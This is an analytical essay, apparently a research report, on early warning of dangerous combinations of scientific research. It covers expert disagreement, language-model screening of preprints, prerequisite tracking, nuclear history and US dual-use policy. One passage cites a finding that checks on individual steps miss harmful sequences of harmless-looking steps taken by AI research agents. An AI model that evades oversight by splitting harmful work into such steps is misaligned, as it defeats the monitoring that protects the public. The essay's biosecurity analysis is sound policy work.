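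Supporters of a monitor could reply that it need only rank candidates by how dangerous they seem, rather than sort them into dangerous and safe. Experts could then read down the list for as long as they had time, which would at least limit their workload.

A program that scores well in a backtest can still rank some real combinations far from the top. Huang and colleagues' program had an AUC-ROC of 0.96, which means it ranked a real combination above a false one 96% of the time. If that rate held for all pairs and triples, an average of 4% of the false ones, or about 1.7 million, would rank above each real one. An expert who spent three minutes on each combination would get through 40,000 in a year. Some real combinations would rank in the top 40,000, but they would mostly be the familiar ones.

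The experts also could not easily check what they had missed. With two dangerous combinations among 42 million candidates, a random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in 2,000 of including either.

Ranking candidates by both likelihood and potential harm would make more sense, as would starting from a feared harm and considering only the components it needs. Both approaches require someone to judge what is dangerous, and experienced reviewers often disagree about that.

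### How well do experts judge danger?

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess four real student projects from a synthetic-biology competition. Eight to 11 reviewers rated each project. Their ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on a scale of dual-use risk. The reviewers' ratings varied as much as those of 49 students who did the same exercise. The reviewers also estimated what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, and their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

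The experts also disagreed about what to do. For each project, they could recommend up to eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the work. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of them, which is little better than chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 precautions per project, and two people choosing that many at random would agree on about 58%.

The experts gave their lowest average risk rating to a project that aimed to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and none of them would have stopped it. The competition's organisers now consider it a near miss, and they tightened their rules afterwards. The organisers may have been too cautious, but an expert's low rating doesn't settle whether a project is dangerous.

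A panel can miss a concern simply because of who is on it. If a share p of all experts would object to a project, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of five includes none of them is (1 − p)^5. A quarter of the experts would have stopped one of the projects, so about 24% of panels would have nobody who wanted to stop it. One expert in eight would have stopped another project, which raises the figure to 51%.

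The problem is worse for a danger that few people recognise. If only one expert in 20 would see it, 77% of five-person panels would include nobody who saw it. A panel would need about 45 reviewers to have a 90% chance of including at least one who did. Choosing reviewers from different fields would require far fewer people than adding more from the same field, provided someone knew which fields mattered.

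Greene and colleagues note that their experts worked alone and could not question the project teams, and they expect groups' judgments to vary less. The study also used only projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, so it probably exaggerates disagreement about research in general. But a first reading that removed the obvious cases would leave borderline projects like these.

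### Can language models do the sorting?

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested an automated filter on 52,713 biology preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. A keyword search for dangerous organisms, laboratory techniques and policy terms kept 2,361. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of those from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more harmful. It scored each paper three times, and 232 averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

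If those 1,000 papers are typical, the filter would flag about 550 preprints, or 1% of the collection, which is a manageable number to read. But if one preprint in 1,000 were dangerous, the collection would contain only 53 dangerous ones. Even if the filter caught all of them, at least nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

GPT-4.1 often gave the same paper different scores on repeat runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is no better than chance, agreement on the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16, while a second model gave them 0.19, so the choice of model could greatly change how many papers need human review.

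Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgement on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers experts would consider dangerous. Their filter scores each paper separately, so a harmless paper that supplied half of a dangerous combination would probably get a low score, if it passed the keyword search.

Newer models are more consistent, at least on a different task. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared how ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human experts judged the quality of 160 abstracts. The models agreed well with one another but only moderately with the experts, and agreement was much less reliable on subjective criteria. Danger is probably harder to judge than quality, because it depends on what other people might do with the work. Models may also agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement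 among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

A direct test would give a model descriptions of research lines written before anyone recognised that combining them was dangerous, mixed with descriptions of harmless ones. The training data of any recent model will include discussion of mirror life, so the test cases would have to be obscure or newer than that data. Few such cases are known, and if a model flagged three out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 19% to 99%.

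## Which signals would give early warning of a dangerous combination?

Analysts have far less to read if they work backwards from a feared harm to the components it requires than if they search every possible combination. If they also track which of those components are still missing, they can see the danger increasing even while each project still looks harmless.

### Tracking what is missing

A prerequisite is a component that a given dangerous capability requires. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard searched for one in the 1930s. Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off two particles whenever one struck it, so he began testing elements to find one. He had not quite reached uranium when other physicists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split it.

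Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction early, but this gave him little influence. Leading British physicists thought it wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He wrote in 1935 that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

A monitor also has to decide which harms to watch for. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests criteria for choosing the AI capabilities that should trigger extra precautions. He looks for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and that carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. He leaves some out because another capability on the list would give early warning of them. A list covering research in general would need similar limits, or it would grow too long to maintain.

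A missing prerequisite is strong evidence that a capability is absent, but the presence of one prerequisite is weak evidence that the capability exists. Karnofsky uses this to make testing AI models cheaper. The most convincing test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. That would be slow and expensive, but a model that fails an easier test of a necessary skill would probably fail the full test too. Similarly, as long as one prerequisite that is truly necessary is clearly out of reach, people monitoring research can check the others less often.

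Suppose a dangerous capability has four independent prerequisites, all missing, and researchers have a 20% chance each year of achieving each one. The chance that a particular prerequisite is still missing after five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that researchers have achieved it is about 67%. The chance that they have achieved all four is 0.67^4, or about 20%.

| Prerequisites still missing | Chance that all are in place within one year | Chance that all are in place within five years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
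|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.16% | 20% | 8.2 |
| Three | 0.8% | 30% | 7.1 |
| Two | 4% | 45% | 5.5 |
| One | 20% | 67% | 3.1 |

A committee reviewing the project behind any one of these prerequisites would see the same 20% chance of producing a harmless component. But the first project to succeed raises the one-year risk from 0.16% to 0.8%, and the last one completes the capability. The scrutiny a project deserves therefore depends on what other people have already achieved, which a committee can't learn from the application.

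The table also shows why planning periods matter. With half the prerequisites in place, the risk is 4% within one year but 45% within five, which is the relevant period if an international agreement takes five years to negotiate.

The same problem arises within a single AI research agent. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that checks on individual steps miss harmful sequences made up of harmless-looking steps. A check on the whole sequence caught most of the sequences that the individual checks missed.

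### When prerequisites share a cause

The example assumes that progress on each prerequisite is independent of progress on the others. In practice, a new instrument, a surge in funding or a better AI model could advance several at once.

Suppose research is equally likely to be in a fast period, when each of four prerequisites has a 35% yearly chance of being met, or a slow one, when each has a 5% chance. The average yearly chance is still 20%. The chance that all four are in place within five years is 61% in the fast period and 0.3% in the slow one, which averages to 31%. Compared with a constant 20% yearly chance, this raises the five-year chance of having all four from 20% to 31%, but lowers the chance of having a given prerequisite from 67% to 56%. Forecasters could therefore be right about every prerequisite separately and still underestimate the risk of the combination.

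A shared cause also makes early successes more informative. If exactly three of the four prerequisites were in place after two years, an analyst could be about 99% sure that this was a fast period. The chance of the last one arriving within the next five years would then be about 88%, compared with 67% if the prerequisites were independent. In the extreme case, all four depend on one event, so the list would show no progress until they all arrived at once.

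The research behind the atomic bomb came close to that extreme. Weart lists nine of the discoveries that made the bomb possible. The first dates from 1934, and the other eight came between December 1938 and the spring of 1940. Once physicists knew that uranium could split, several laboratories asked the same follow-up questions, and they published three of the answers in March 1939 alone. Anyone who had judged the pace by the quiet years after 1934 would have expected these discoveries to take much longer.

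### Other routes and mistaken lists

A dangerous capability may also be reachable by more than one route. If there are two separate routes, each with four missing prerequisites like those in the example, the chance that at least one route is complete within five years is 37%. With five routes it is 68%, about the same as for a single route with only one prerequisite missing. Someone monitoring only one of the five routes would miss the completion of any of the others.

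Analysts should pay most attention to components that every known route to a dangerous capability needs, because people can bypass the others. Mirror life, for example, has at least two conceivable routes, since someone might build a mirror cell from parts or convert a natural one.

Experts can also get the list wrong. In 1939 the leading French physicists thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart points out that they were correct about the only design then under discussion, which needed tons of natural uranium. Later designs avoided this obstacle by using either plutonium, which nobody had discovered in 1939, or the rare form of uranium that splits easily, which nobody had seriously considered separating in sufficient quantity.

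German scientists made the opposite mistake by assuming a prerequisite that didn't exist. They wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, so they tried to use deuterium, which they never had enough of. A monitor that made the same mistake would be reassured by a shortage of deuterium, even though a reactor could be built without it.

One safeguard is to ask independent experts from time to time how someone could do without the component that seems hardest to obtain. Their answers would be information hazards, so probably only a few people could see the most useful version of the list.

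### Ranking the signals

Analysts can use a prerequisite list to decide where to look, but they also need signs that something is changing. Any ranking of these signs is partly a judgement, because the evidence comes from separate studies and a few historical cases. The table lists six signs, roughly from earliest to latest.

| Signal | When it appears | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared citations, or increasingly similar language | Often years before a joint invention | Very easily, since related fields may never combine |
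| Joint funding | Usually before the joint work starts | Fairly easily, though the stated aim helps; private and secret funding may not show |
| Researchers moving between fields | Before or with the first joint results | Very easily, since people move for many reasons |
| A tool that removes a bottleneck | Before the prerequisites it speeds up | Fairly easily, since most uses are harmless |
| A missing prerequisite falling into place | Late, though other prerequisites may still be missing | Less easily, if the list is right |
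| Sudden silence in a field | Usually after the main discoveries | Very easily, unless the field was busy before |

Shared citations appear early and help to predict combinations, but they don't show whether the result would be harmful. Joint funding looks like a better compromise, because applicants state in a grant proposal what they hope to make, often before they have started. Applicants did this in a 2019 proposal for mirror cells.

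A tool that removes a bottleneck can matter more than any single discovery. In the example with four independent prerequisites, a tool that doubled the yearly chance for all of them, from 20% to 40%, would raise the five-year risk from 20% to 72%, slightly more than the risk with three prerequisites already in place. If the tool helped with only two, say because the others required laboratory work, the risk would rise to 38%. Analysts should therefore revise the whole list when such a tool is announced, even if no prerequisite has changed.

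The clearest signal is that a prerequisite has been met, but the scientists responsible may not recognise it. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards making plutonium. According to Weart, they had not connected their work with the fission problem. Louis Turner had predicted the remaining steps in a paper that Szilard persuaded him to withhold, but he did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. A monitor therefore can't rely on scientists to report that they have met a prerequisite.

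In April 1939 a French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany reacted quickly to this signal and alerted their governments, which responded by supporting nuclear research. Some readers can therefore take evidence of a danger as a reason to pursue the research.

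Several weak signals provide less evidence together when one causes the others. Suppose the odds that two fields are heading towards a dangerous combination are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a joint grant, researchers moving between the fields, and papers citing work from both are each ten times as likely when fields are heading towards such a combination as when they aren't. If the three signals are independent, seeing all of them raises the odds to 1 to 1. But a joint grant may pay researchers to move between the fields, and they will then cite work from both. In that case the second and third signals add little, and the odds stay close to 1 to 100.

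### Forecasting from scientific papers

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson used scientific papers to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Papers had linked each to blood viscosity, or thickness, but none had linked the two directly. King concludes that new hypotheses can lie hidden in the literature because no one can read and integrate all the relevant papers.

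An analyst can use Swanson's method to work backwards from a harm, first finding what would make it possible and then looking for unrelated research that affects those conditions. But the number of possible paths grows quickly with each step. If each concept is connected to 100 others, two steps give 10,000 paths and three steps give a million.

Mario Krenn and co-authors automated a broader search in *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence* (2023). They used more than 143,000 papers to build a network of over 64,000 concepts in AI research, connecting two concepts when they appeared in the same paper. They then tested ten methods of predicting which unconnected concepts would later be connected. The best methods relied on network features that people had carefully chosen, rather than learning everything from the raw network.

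The network shows how useful ideas spread, but it has the same base-rate problem as patents. It contains about two billion possible pairs of concepts. Even a program with an AUC-ROC of 0.9 would, on average, rank about 200 million false pairs above each real one. Restricting the search to concepts connected with a known prerequisite would remove most of the false pairs.

Xuemei Gu and Krenn extended the approach in *Forecasting high-impact research topics* (2024). They used a network built from more than 21 million papers to predict how much attention scientists would give to pairings of concepts that no one had yet published on. These predictions could help a monitor ignore pairings of little interest, but scientists' attention is a poor substitute for a judgement about harm.

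Feng Shi and James Evans studied the combinations that such forecasts miss. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), they used a model to estimate how likely each combination was in tens of millions of papers and patents. A paper's contents were its keywords, and its contexts were the journals it cited. Papers and patents whose combinations had a low estimated probability were more likely to be among the 10% most cited.

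These surprising advances most often came from scientists in one field who published a solution to a problem for readers in a distant field, and rarely from one person with a broad background or from a mixed team. This pattern is the best reason to watch researchers who cross between fields. An immunologist's first paper in a chemistry journal may be more informative than the tenth paper by a chemist and an immunologist who have always worked together.

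Because forecasting programs favour familiar combinations, a monitor would usually learn of surprising ones only when an outsider published them. Publication could still come years before a patent. A monitor could use the programs to flag new papers they had rated unlikely, then check whether any of them supplied a missing prerequisite.

### How hard are scattered facts to put together?

Sometimes all the necessary facts are public and the remaining obstacle is finding and connecting them. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this obstacle by asking AI models 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines and scoring how much harm the answers could do.

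Part of the score measures what an answer adds to public knowledge. Software extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches for each one on the web and in specialist databases. It then rates each claim as easy, moderate or hard to find, and the difficulty of integrating the scattered sources as low, medium or high. Even if every claim is public, the answer can receive a high rating if it is the first to combine fragments from different disciplines into a workable plan.

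This measure is one of the few published ones that treat combination itself as a source of danger. Disagreement among experts makes danger hard to judge, and the measure also reduces that disagreement. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rated answers to 173 questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.57 when they gave a single score for harmfulness. It was 0.77 when they rated only what an answer added, and 0.81 when they rated only whether someone could carry it out.

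Separating the questions helped AI judges too. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate directly what the answers added, its agreement with the experts was 0.40, compared with 0.72 when it used the step-by-step search and ratings. The human ratings took almost an hour and a half per sample, plus more than half an hour for each round of review, so automating them would save a lot of time.

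The overall score is less useful for early warning. It multiplies the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, by (E + N)/8, where E is how executable the answer is and N is how much it adds, both from 1 to 4. A refusal scores zero. A complete set of instructions with nothing new (E = 4, N = 1) gets the same score as an answer to the same question that joins scattered facts for the first time but leaves out the practical details (E = 1, N = 4). The second matters more for early warning because the details may follow, so a monitor should track N separately.

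SciHazard scores AI answers, not fields of research, and its questions start from regulated substances and documented kinds of attack, so it would need adapting before it could help track prerequisites. An analyst could take a fixed set of public facts and rate every few months how hard they are to combine. If the rating fell from high to medium, the danger would have grown even without a new discovery. There is already some reason to expect such a fall, because AI agents that search and combine sources scored 32.3% higher for harm, on average, than standard language models.

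### Patents arrive late

Patents are much slower than any of these sources. In July 2024, US patent applicants waited an average of more than 19.7 months after filing for the patent office's first reply, according to Huang and colleagues. That reply often only starts a negotiation, so the patent itself may come much later.

Methods that depend on later citations add a further delay. Érdi and colleagues cite earlier research in which new patents were most likely to cite an existing patent about 15 months after it was granted. Even if the patent office granted a patent in its first reply, citations would not peak until nearly three years after filing. Citations from other fields, which matter most for finding combinations, can keep arriving for many years.

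Analysts can avoid some of this delay. Co-citation relies on the earlier documents that a new patent cites, so they can use it as soon as the patent appears. They can also study the text of most US applications 18 months after filing, when these become public whether or not an examiner has replied. But 18 months is still a long time if the underlying research is moving quickly.

AI progress makes the delay more harmful. A report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures how long a task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time it takes a skilled person. This time horizon, mostly for software tasks, now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

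At the newer rate, the time horizon would grow about 44-fold during the 19.7 months an applicant waited for a first reply, and about 800-fold by the time citations peaked. Someone monitoring patents would therefore see choices that inventors made with much weaker tools, and would probably overestimate how long it might take someone to combine two components.

These multiples do not mean that research will go 800 times faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

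*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models do less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI may therefore speed up steps with checkable answers well before it becomes good at choosing which research to combine. Analysts should shorten their forecasts most for prerequisites that consist of software or calculation, and less for those that depend on slow experiments.

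### What silence can reveal

The best-known case of a lack of publications serving as a warning involves the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In the popular version, told in Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, who promptly started a Soviet programme.

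According to Weart, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists continued until mid-1940, when Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send such papers to his committee before publication. The American silence had lasted almost two years when Flerov wrote his letter in April 1942, and he correctly took it as a sign of secret work on fission.

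The letter's effect is much less certain. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flerov already wanted nuclear research to resume and had failed to convince his colleagues or officials. The missing papers made him more determined. The reviewer doubts whether the letter alone would have changed anything, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it.

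The Soviet government also had better evidence. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a spy's copy of a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, about five months after Flerov's letter, when intelligence about German work had also arrived. The project began slowly.

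Flerov could interpret the silence because he knew that other physicists would normally have discussed his result. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes an account in which the lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The blog suggests that the 1939 pact between Stalin and Hitler could also explain the lack of response.

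Soviet physicists also stopped publishing nuclear research, because most of them moved to other war work after Germany invaded in 1941 and the research stopped. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated how much material a bomb would need, but the war prevented them from publishing the result. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist.

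A gap in publications is also informative only in a busy field, and new combinations usually begin as small topics. If a country's scientists publish an average of 20 papers a year on a topic, at random times, the chance of none appearing for six months is about one in 22,000. If they publish four a year, it is about 14%. Someone monitoring 1,000 topics of that smaller size would expect about 135 to have no papers in any half-year by chance alone.

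The American silence began only after physicists had made all nine discoveries on Weart's list. That was too late to warn anyone hoping to stop the science, but the first bomb test was still five years away, so a rival who noticed the silence had time to catch up. Voluntary restraint now makes silence harder to interpret. Researchers have reportedly stopped trying to create mirror bacteria, so a monitor would expect a lack of papers on the subject whether everyone was keeping to that decision or someone was working in secret.

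## Do dual-use and arms control rules look for combinations?

Dual-use and arms control rules mostly don't look for combinations. Review committees and officials usually judge one project, one order or one technology at a time, so they may not see a dangerous combination until someone proposes to complete it. A few expert groups do compare fields, but they can only advise.

### How dual-use lists work

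Until this year, US reviewers relied on lists. Under the 2012 policy, a project needed closer review if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins and could produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful. The 2024 policy covered more agents and divided the riskiest work into dual-use research of concern and research that could give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic. NIH told applicants that scientists who thought a project might fit either category had to work with a committee at their institution to decide whether it did.

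European funders also ask each applicant about dual use. Brockmann and colleagues report that three large British funders changed their application forms in 2005 to take account of dual-use research. In 2014 the European Union began asking applicants to its main research programme whether their work involved goods or technology that would need an export licence.

The US lists already contained a simple rule about combinations. They paired fifteen agents with seven effects, making 105 possible pairs, each more worrying than either half alone. But the rule applied only when both halves were in the same project. Suppose one laboratory develops a technique in a harmless microbe while another studies a listed pathogen by ordinary methods. Neither project matches a pair. If a third laboratory proposed to use the technique on the pathogen, its project might match one, and reviewers could then restrict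 the work. Reviewers can use such lists to catch the last step of a combination if the person taking it applies for funding and answers honestly.

A list of known pathogens also can't include an organism that nobody has made, so the 2019 grant to build mirror cells would have passed a check against such a list, however carefully the reviewers applied it.

### US policy since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to pause "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make biological agents more dangerous) and to replace the 2024 policy. Under interim rules that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or places with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the resulting dispute, reports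 that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and it also supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of research.

The United States Government policy no longer uses a fixed list of agents and now covers any microbe or toxin capable of causing harm, but it still lists outcomes. Agencies may not fund research with a biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or evade detection, and recreating an extinct agent.

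Research that might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead only after a single national board has checked that it doesn't meet the definition. The threshold is a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists must keep evaluating their work after it starts. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop and notify their funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

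Many scientists find the policy unclear, though US officials present it as "a single, clear standard". According to Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiology society ASM says it would prefer investment in safe facilities and training to a ban that might stop useful work.

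Much depends on guidance that funding agencies were due to issue by 17 November. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed NIH's guidance as pending and the research NIH had flagged as on hold.

### What the new policy would catch

Dropping the list of agents helps with some combinations, since reviewers no longer have to approve a project just because its organism is new or unlisted. But they still judge only what each project could do by itself.

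| Combination | Would the 2026 policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| One federally funded project joins a harmful property to a pathogen | Yes, if it meets the definition |
| A federally funded project sets out to build a mirror organism | Yes, a footnote names this case |
| Two funded projects each supply one harmless component | No, unless experts would expect one of them to produce the dangerous result |
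| Software designs a new agent, with no laboratory work | No, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved |
| A funded laboratory proposes to make the agent that the software designed | Yes, if it meets the definition |
| A company with no federal research money combines the components | No, although the government encourages it to run similar checks |
| The components come from computing or engineering, and the harm has nothing to do with biology | No, the policy covers only life sciences |

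The policy covers parts of a microorganism only if they can cause harm themselves, so a chemist making an inert mirror protein can truthfully declare that the work is safe. But nobody has to record that the protein now exists, so reviewers of the next proposal may not know how few components are still missing.

One clause could cover some combinations. A scientist whose project the national board has reviewed should stop and report it if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk, and another laboratory's publication could well be such a change. But the board reviews only projects that already look potentially dangerous, and the components of a dangerous combination may never look dangerous enough to be reviewed.

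The board is better placed than any university committee to notice combinations because it handles proposals from every federal funding agency, but its job is to make a recommendation on each proposal. The policy requires members with expertise in microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity and law enforcement, among other fields. It doesn't mention chemistry, immunology or ecology, three of the fields that mattered most in recognising the danger of mirror life, though the board can add others.

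The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is safe. If a combination depends on two such projects, the chance that a random quarter includes both is 0.25², or about 6%. For three projects, it is 1.6%. Even if the audit included every project in the combination, the auditors would be checking whether each declaration was correct, and all of them would be.

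The policy does provide for monitoring advances in one combination of fields, biology and AI. The White House science office will convene a group of officials from several agencies to do this. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose this instead of refusing to fund biological research that uses AI. That seems sensible, given how much ordinary biology now uses AI. But the policy gives the group no power to delay anything and no duty to publish what it finds.

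Two related US rules also work one case at a time. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. Committees at each institution would still do the reviewing. In November, NIH told the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow national screening rules, starting in July 2027. Screening is useful because it checks a component that many projects need. But Brockmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that complex supply chains make it hard to connect related orders, which someone looking for combinations would need to do.

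### Experts who compare fields

Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, has held a conference series called Spiez CONVERGENCE since 2014 for people from universities, industry and arms control. The series began with the overlap between chemistry and biology. Mogl and Schmidt (2018), in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, list genome editing and synthetic biology among that year's subjects. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) describes a broader aim of examining how various disciplines are converging and what this could mean for the chemical and biological weapons conventions and for export controls.

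The most striking result of the series was the toxic-molecule exercise, which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals carried out to prepare for one of the conferences. A question from outside the company's field was enough to prompt it. Asking that question took much less work than screening 42 million combinations of patent codes, but someone at Spiez first had to suspect that drug discovery was worth asking about.

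Governments' use of the results is harder to trace. Brockmann and colleagues report that the conferences repeatedly discussed 3D printing, and that briefings followed for the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Schmidt and Mogl state in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* that the laboratory alone is responsible for its report, which is not an official Swiss position and which governments are free to ignore.

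The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more formal system. The OPCW, which implements it, has a scientific advisory board of 25 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The board reports regularly on new science, writes a longer review for the conference that states hold every five years, and can set up temporary groups with outside specialists. One group studied the convergence of chemistry and biology. Stefan Mogl of Spiez Laboratory, a member of the group, presented its final report to the states in the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2013 (Mogl, 2013, *OPCW SAB TWG Convergence in Chemistry and Biology*). Another group produced the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

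The Biological Weapons Convention had no such board when Brockmann and colleagues examined it in 2019. States reviewed new science through voluntary papers, which only the same small group submitted often. Independent scientists and companies mostly had to present their views at side events and poster sessions. The convention's support unit had three staff and no specific responsibility for reviewing science, and in 2018 states had to shorten their annual meeting because of unpaid contributions. States had discussed drones and cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order online, but had produced no concrete new guidance.

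Seven years later, states still haven't agreed on what should replace this arrangement. In August, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, held meetings with the support unit on designing a lasting system for scientific advice. The present system depends on which governments decide to write a paper. A board could choose its members for their range of knowledge, though that would not guarantee that anyone looked for combinations.

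The convention bans any biological agent that has no peaceful justification, without naming specific agents, so unlike a list, it would cover a weapon made from a completely new combination. That gives states grounds to act once they know about a weapon. The convention helps much less with earlier research, on which it is vague, and it doesn't require anyone to search for the components.

### Gaps between the regimes

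*Bio Plus X* is the most direct study of how the rules handle combinations of fields. Brockmann and colleagues interviewed officials and technical experts and drew on discussions at a security conference in 2018. They considered what 3D printing, AI and robotics could each add to biology, and compared the risks with the existing rules.

They found that all three could make some steps in developing or producing a biological weapon easier by automating manual work. The technologies could also help with delivery, and they expose more biological data to theft or tampering. Companies develop most of these technologies for ordinary customers, so governments have less control than they had over earlier military technology. Brockmann and colleagues also warned against exaggerating the risk, because automation helps with only some of the steps and the expertise needed for the rest was still a serious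 obstacle for most groups. That judgement dates from 2019, when AI systems could do far less, so the part about expertise needs rechecking.

Their finding about the rules has held up better. They concluded that treaties and export control groups interact much less than the technologies they cover. In 2019 the Australia Group had 43 participants and dealt with chemical and biological materials. The Missile Technology Control Regime had 35 and dealt with missiles and large drones. Their lists overlap, but joint discussions met resistance, mainly because the two groups have different members. Most forums did not discuss convergence, largely because it fell outside their mandates.

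For example, officials may control the lasers in some 3D printers because they could be used in conventional weapons, without considering whether the same printers matter for biology. Nobody would then have checked whether the control is strict enough for biological risks, though it might happen to be.

Export officials can use "catch-all" rules to control combinations that no list includes. Under these rules, an exporter may need a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend to use it for a weapon of mass destruction. A small commercial drone normally needs no export licence, but it would need one if there were persuasive information that the buyer wanted it for such a weapon. The rules can therefore cover any combination, but only if officials have learned of someone's harmful intentions, and nobody had such intentions in a case like mirror life.

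Much research also falls outside export controls. The Australia Group exempts basic science and public information, though officials find it hard to say where basic science ends. In 2012 the Dutch authorities required a scientist to apply for an export licence before publishing a paper on bird flu. A US team published similar work, and its licensing authority did not intervene. Differences between the two studies may partly explain why they were treated differently, but anyone who wanted to combine the results could read both papers.

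Biology, 3D printing, AI and robotics can form six pairs, four triples and one set of four, but the main chapters of *Bio Plus X* examine only the three pairs that include biology. Brockmann and colleagues do mention one triple, robotic laboratories that produce data for AI to analyse, which may now be the most important case. But they studied whole fields, so their warnings are also too broad to help a funder choose which project to examine.

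They recommended a scientific board for the Biological Weapons Convention and national "Biology Plus X" groups that include officials from export licensing and the ministries of health, science, economy and foreign affairs. A national group would cost little and bring together people who each see part of the problem, but it would still need scientists who could recognise a danger that isn't on any list.

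### How good are horizon scans?

Many of these bodies use horizon scanning, an organised attempt to spot developments before they become important. In a typical scan, experts propose topics, score them privately, discuss them and score them again. In 2021, WHO published a scan of dual-use concerns in the life sciences.

People rarely check how a scan turned out, but conservation scientists led by William Sutherland did. Ten years after their first global scan, they reviewed its 15 topics. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

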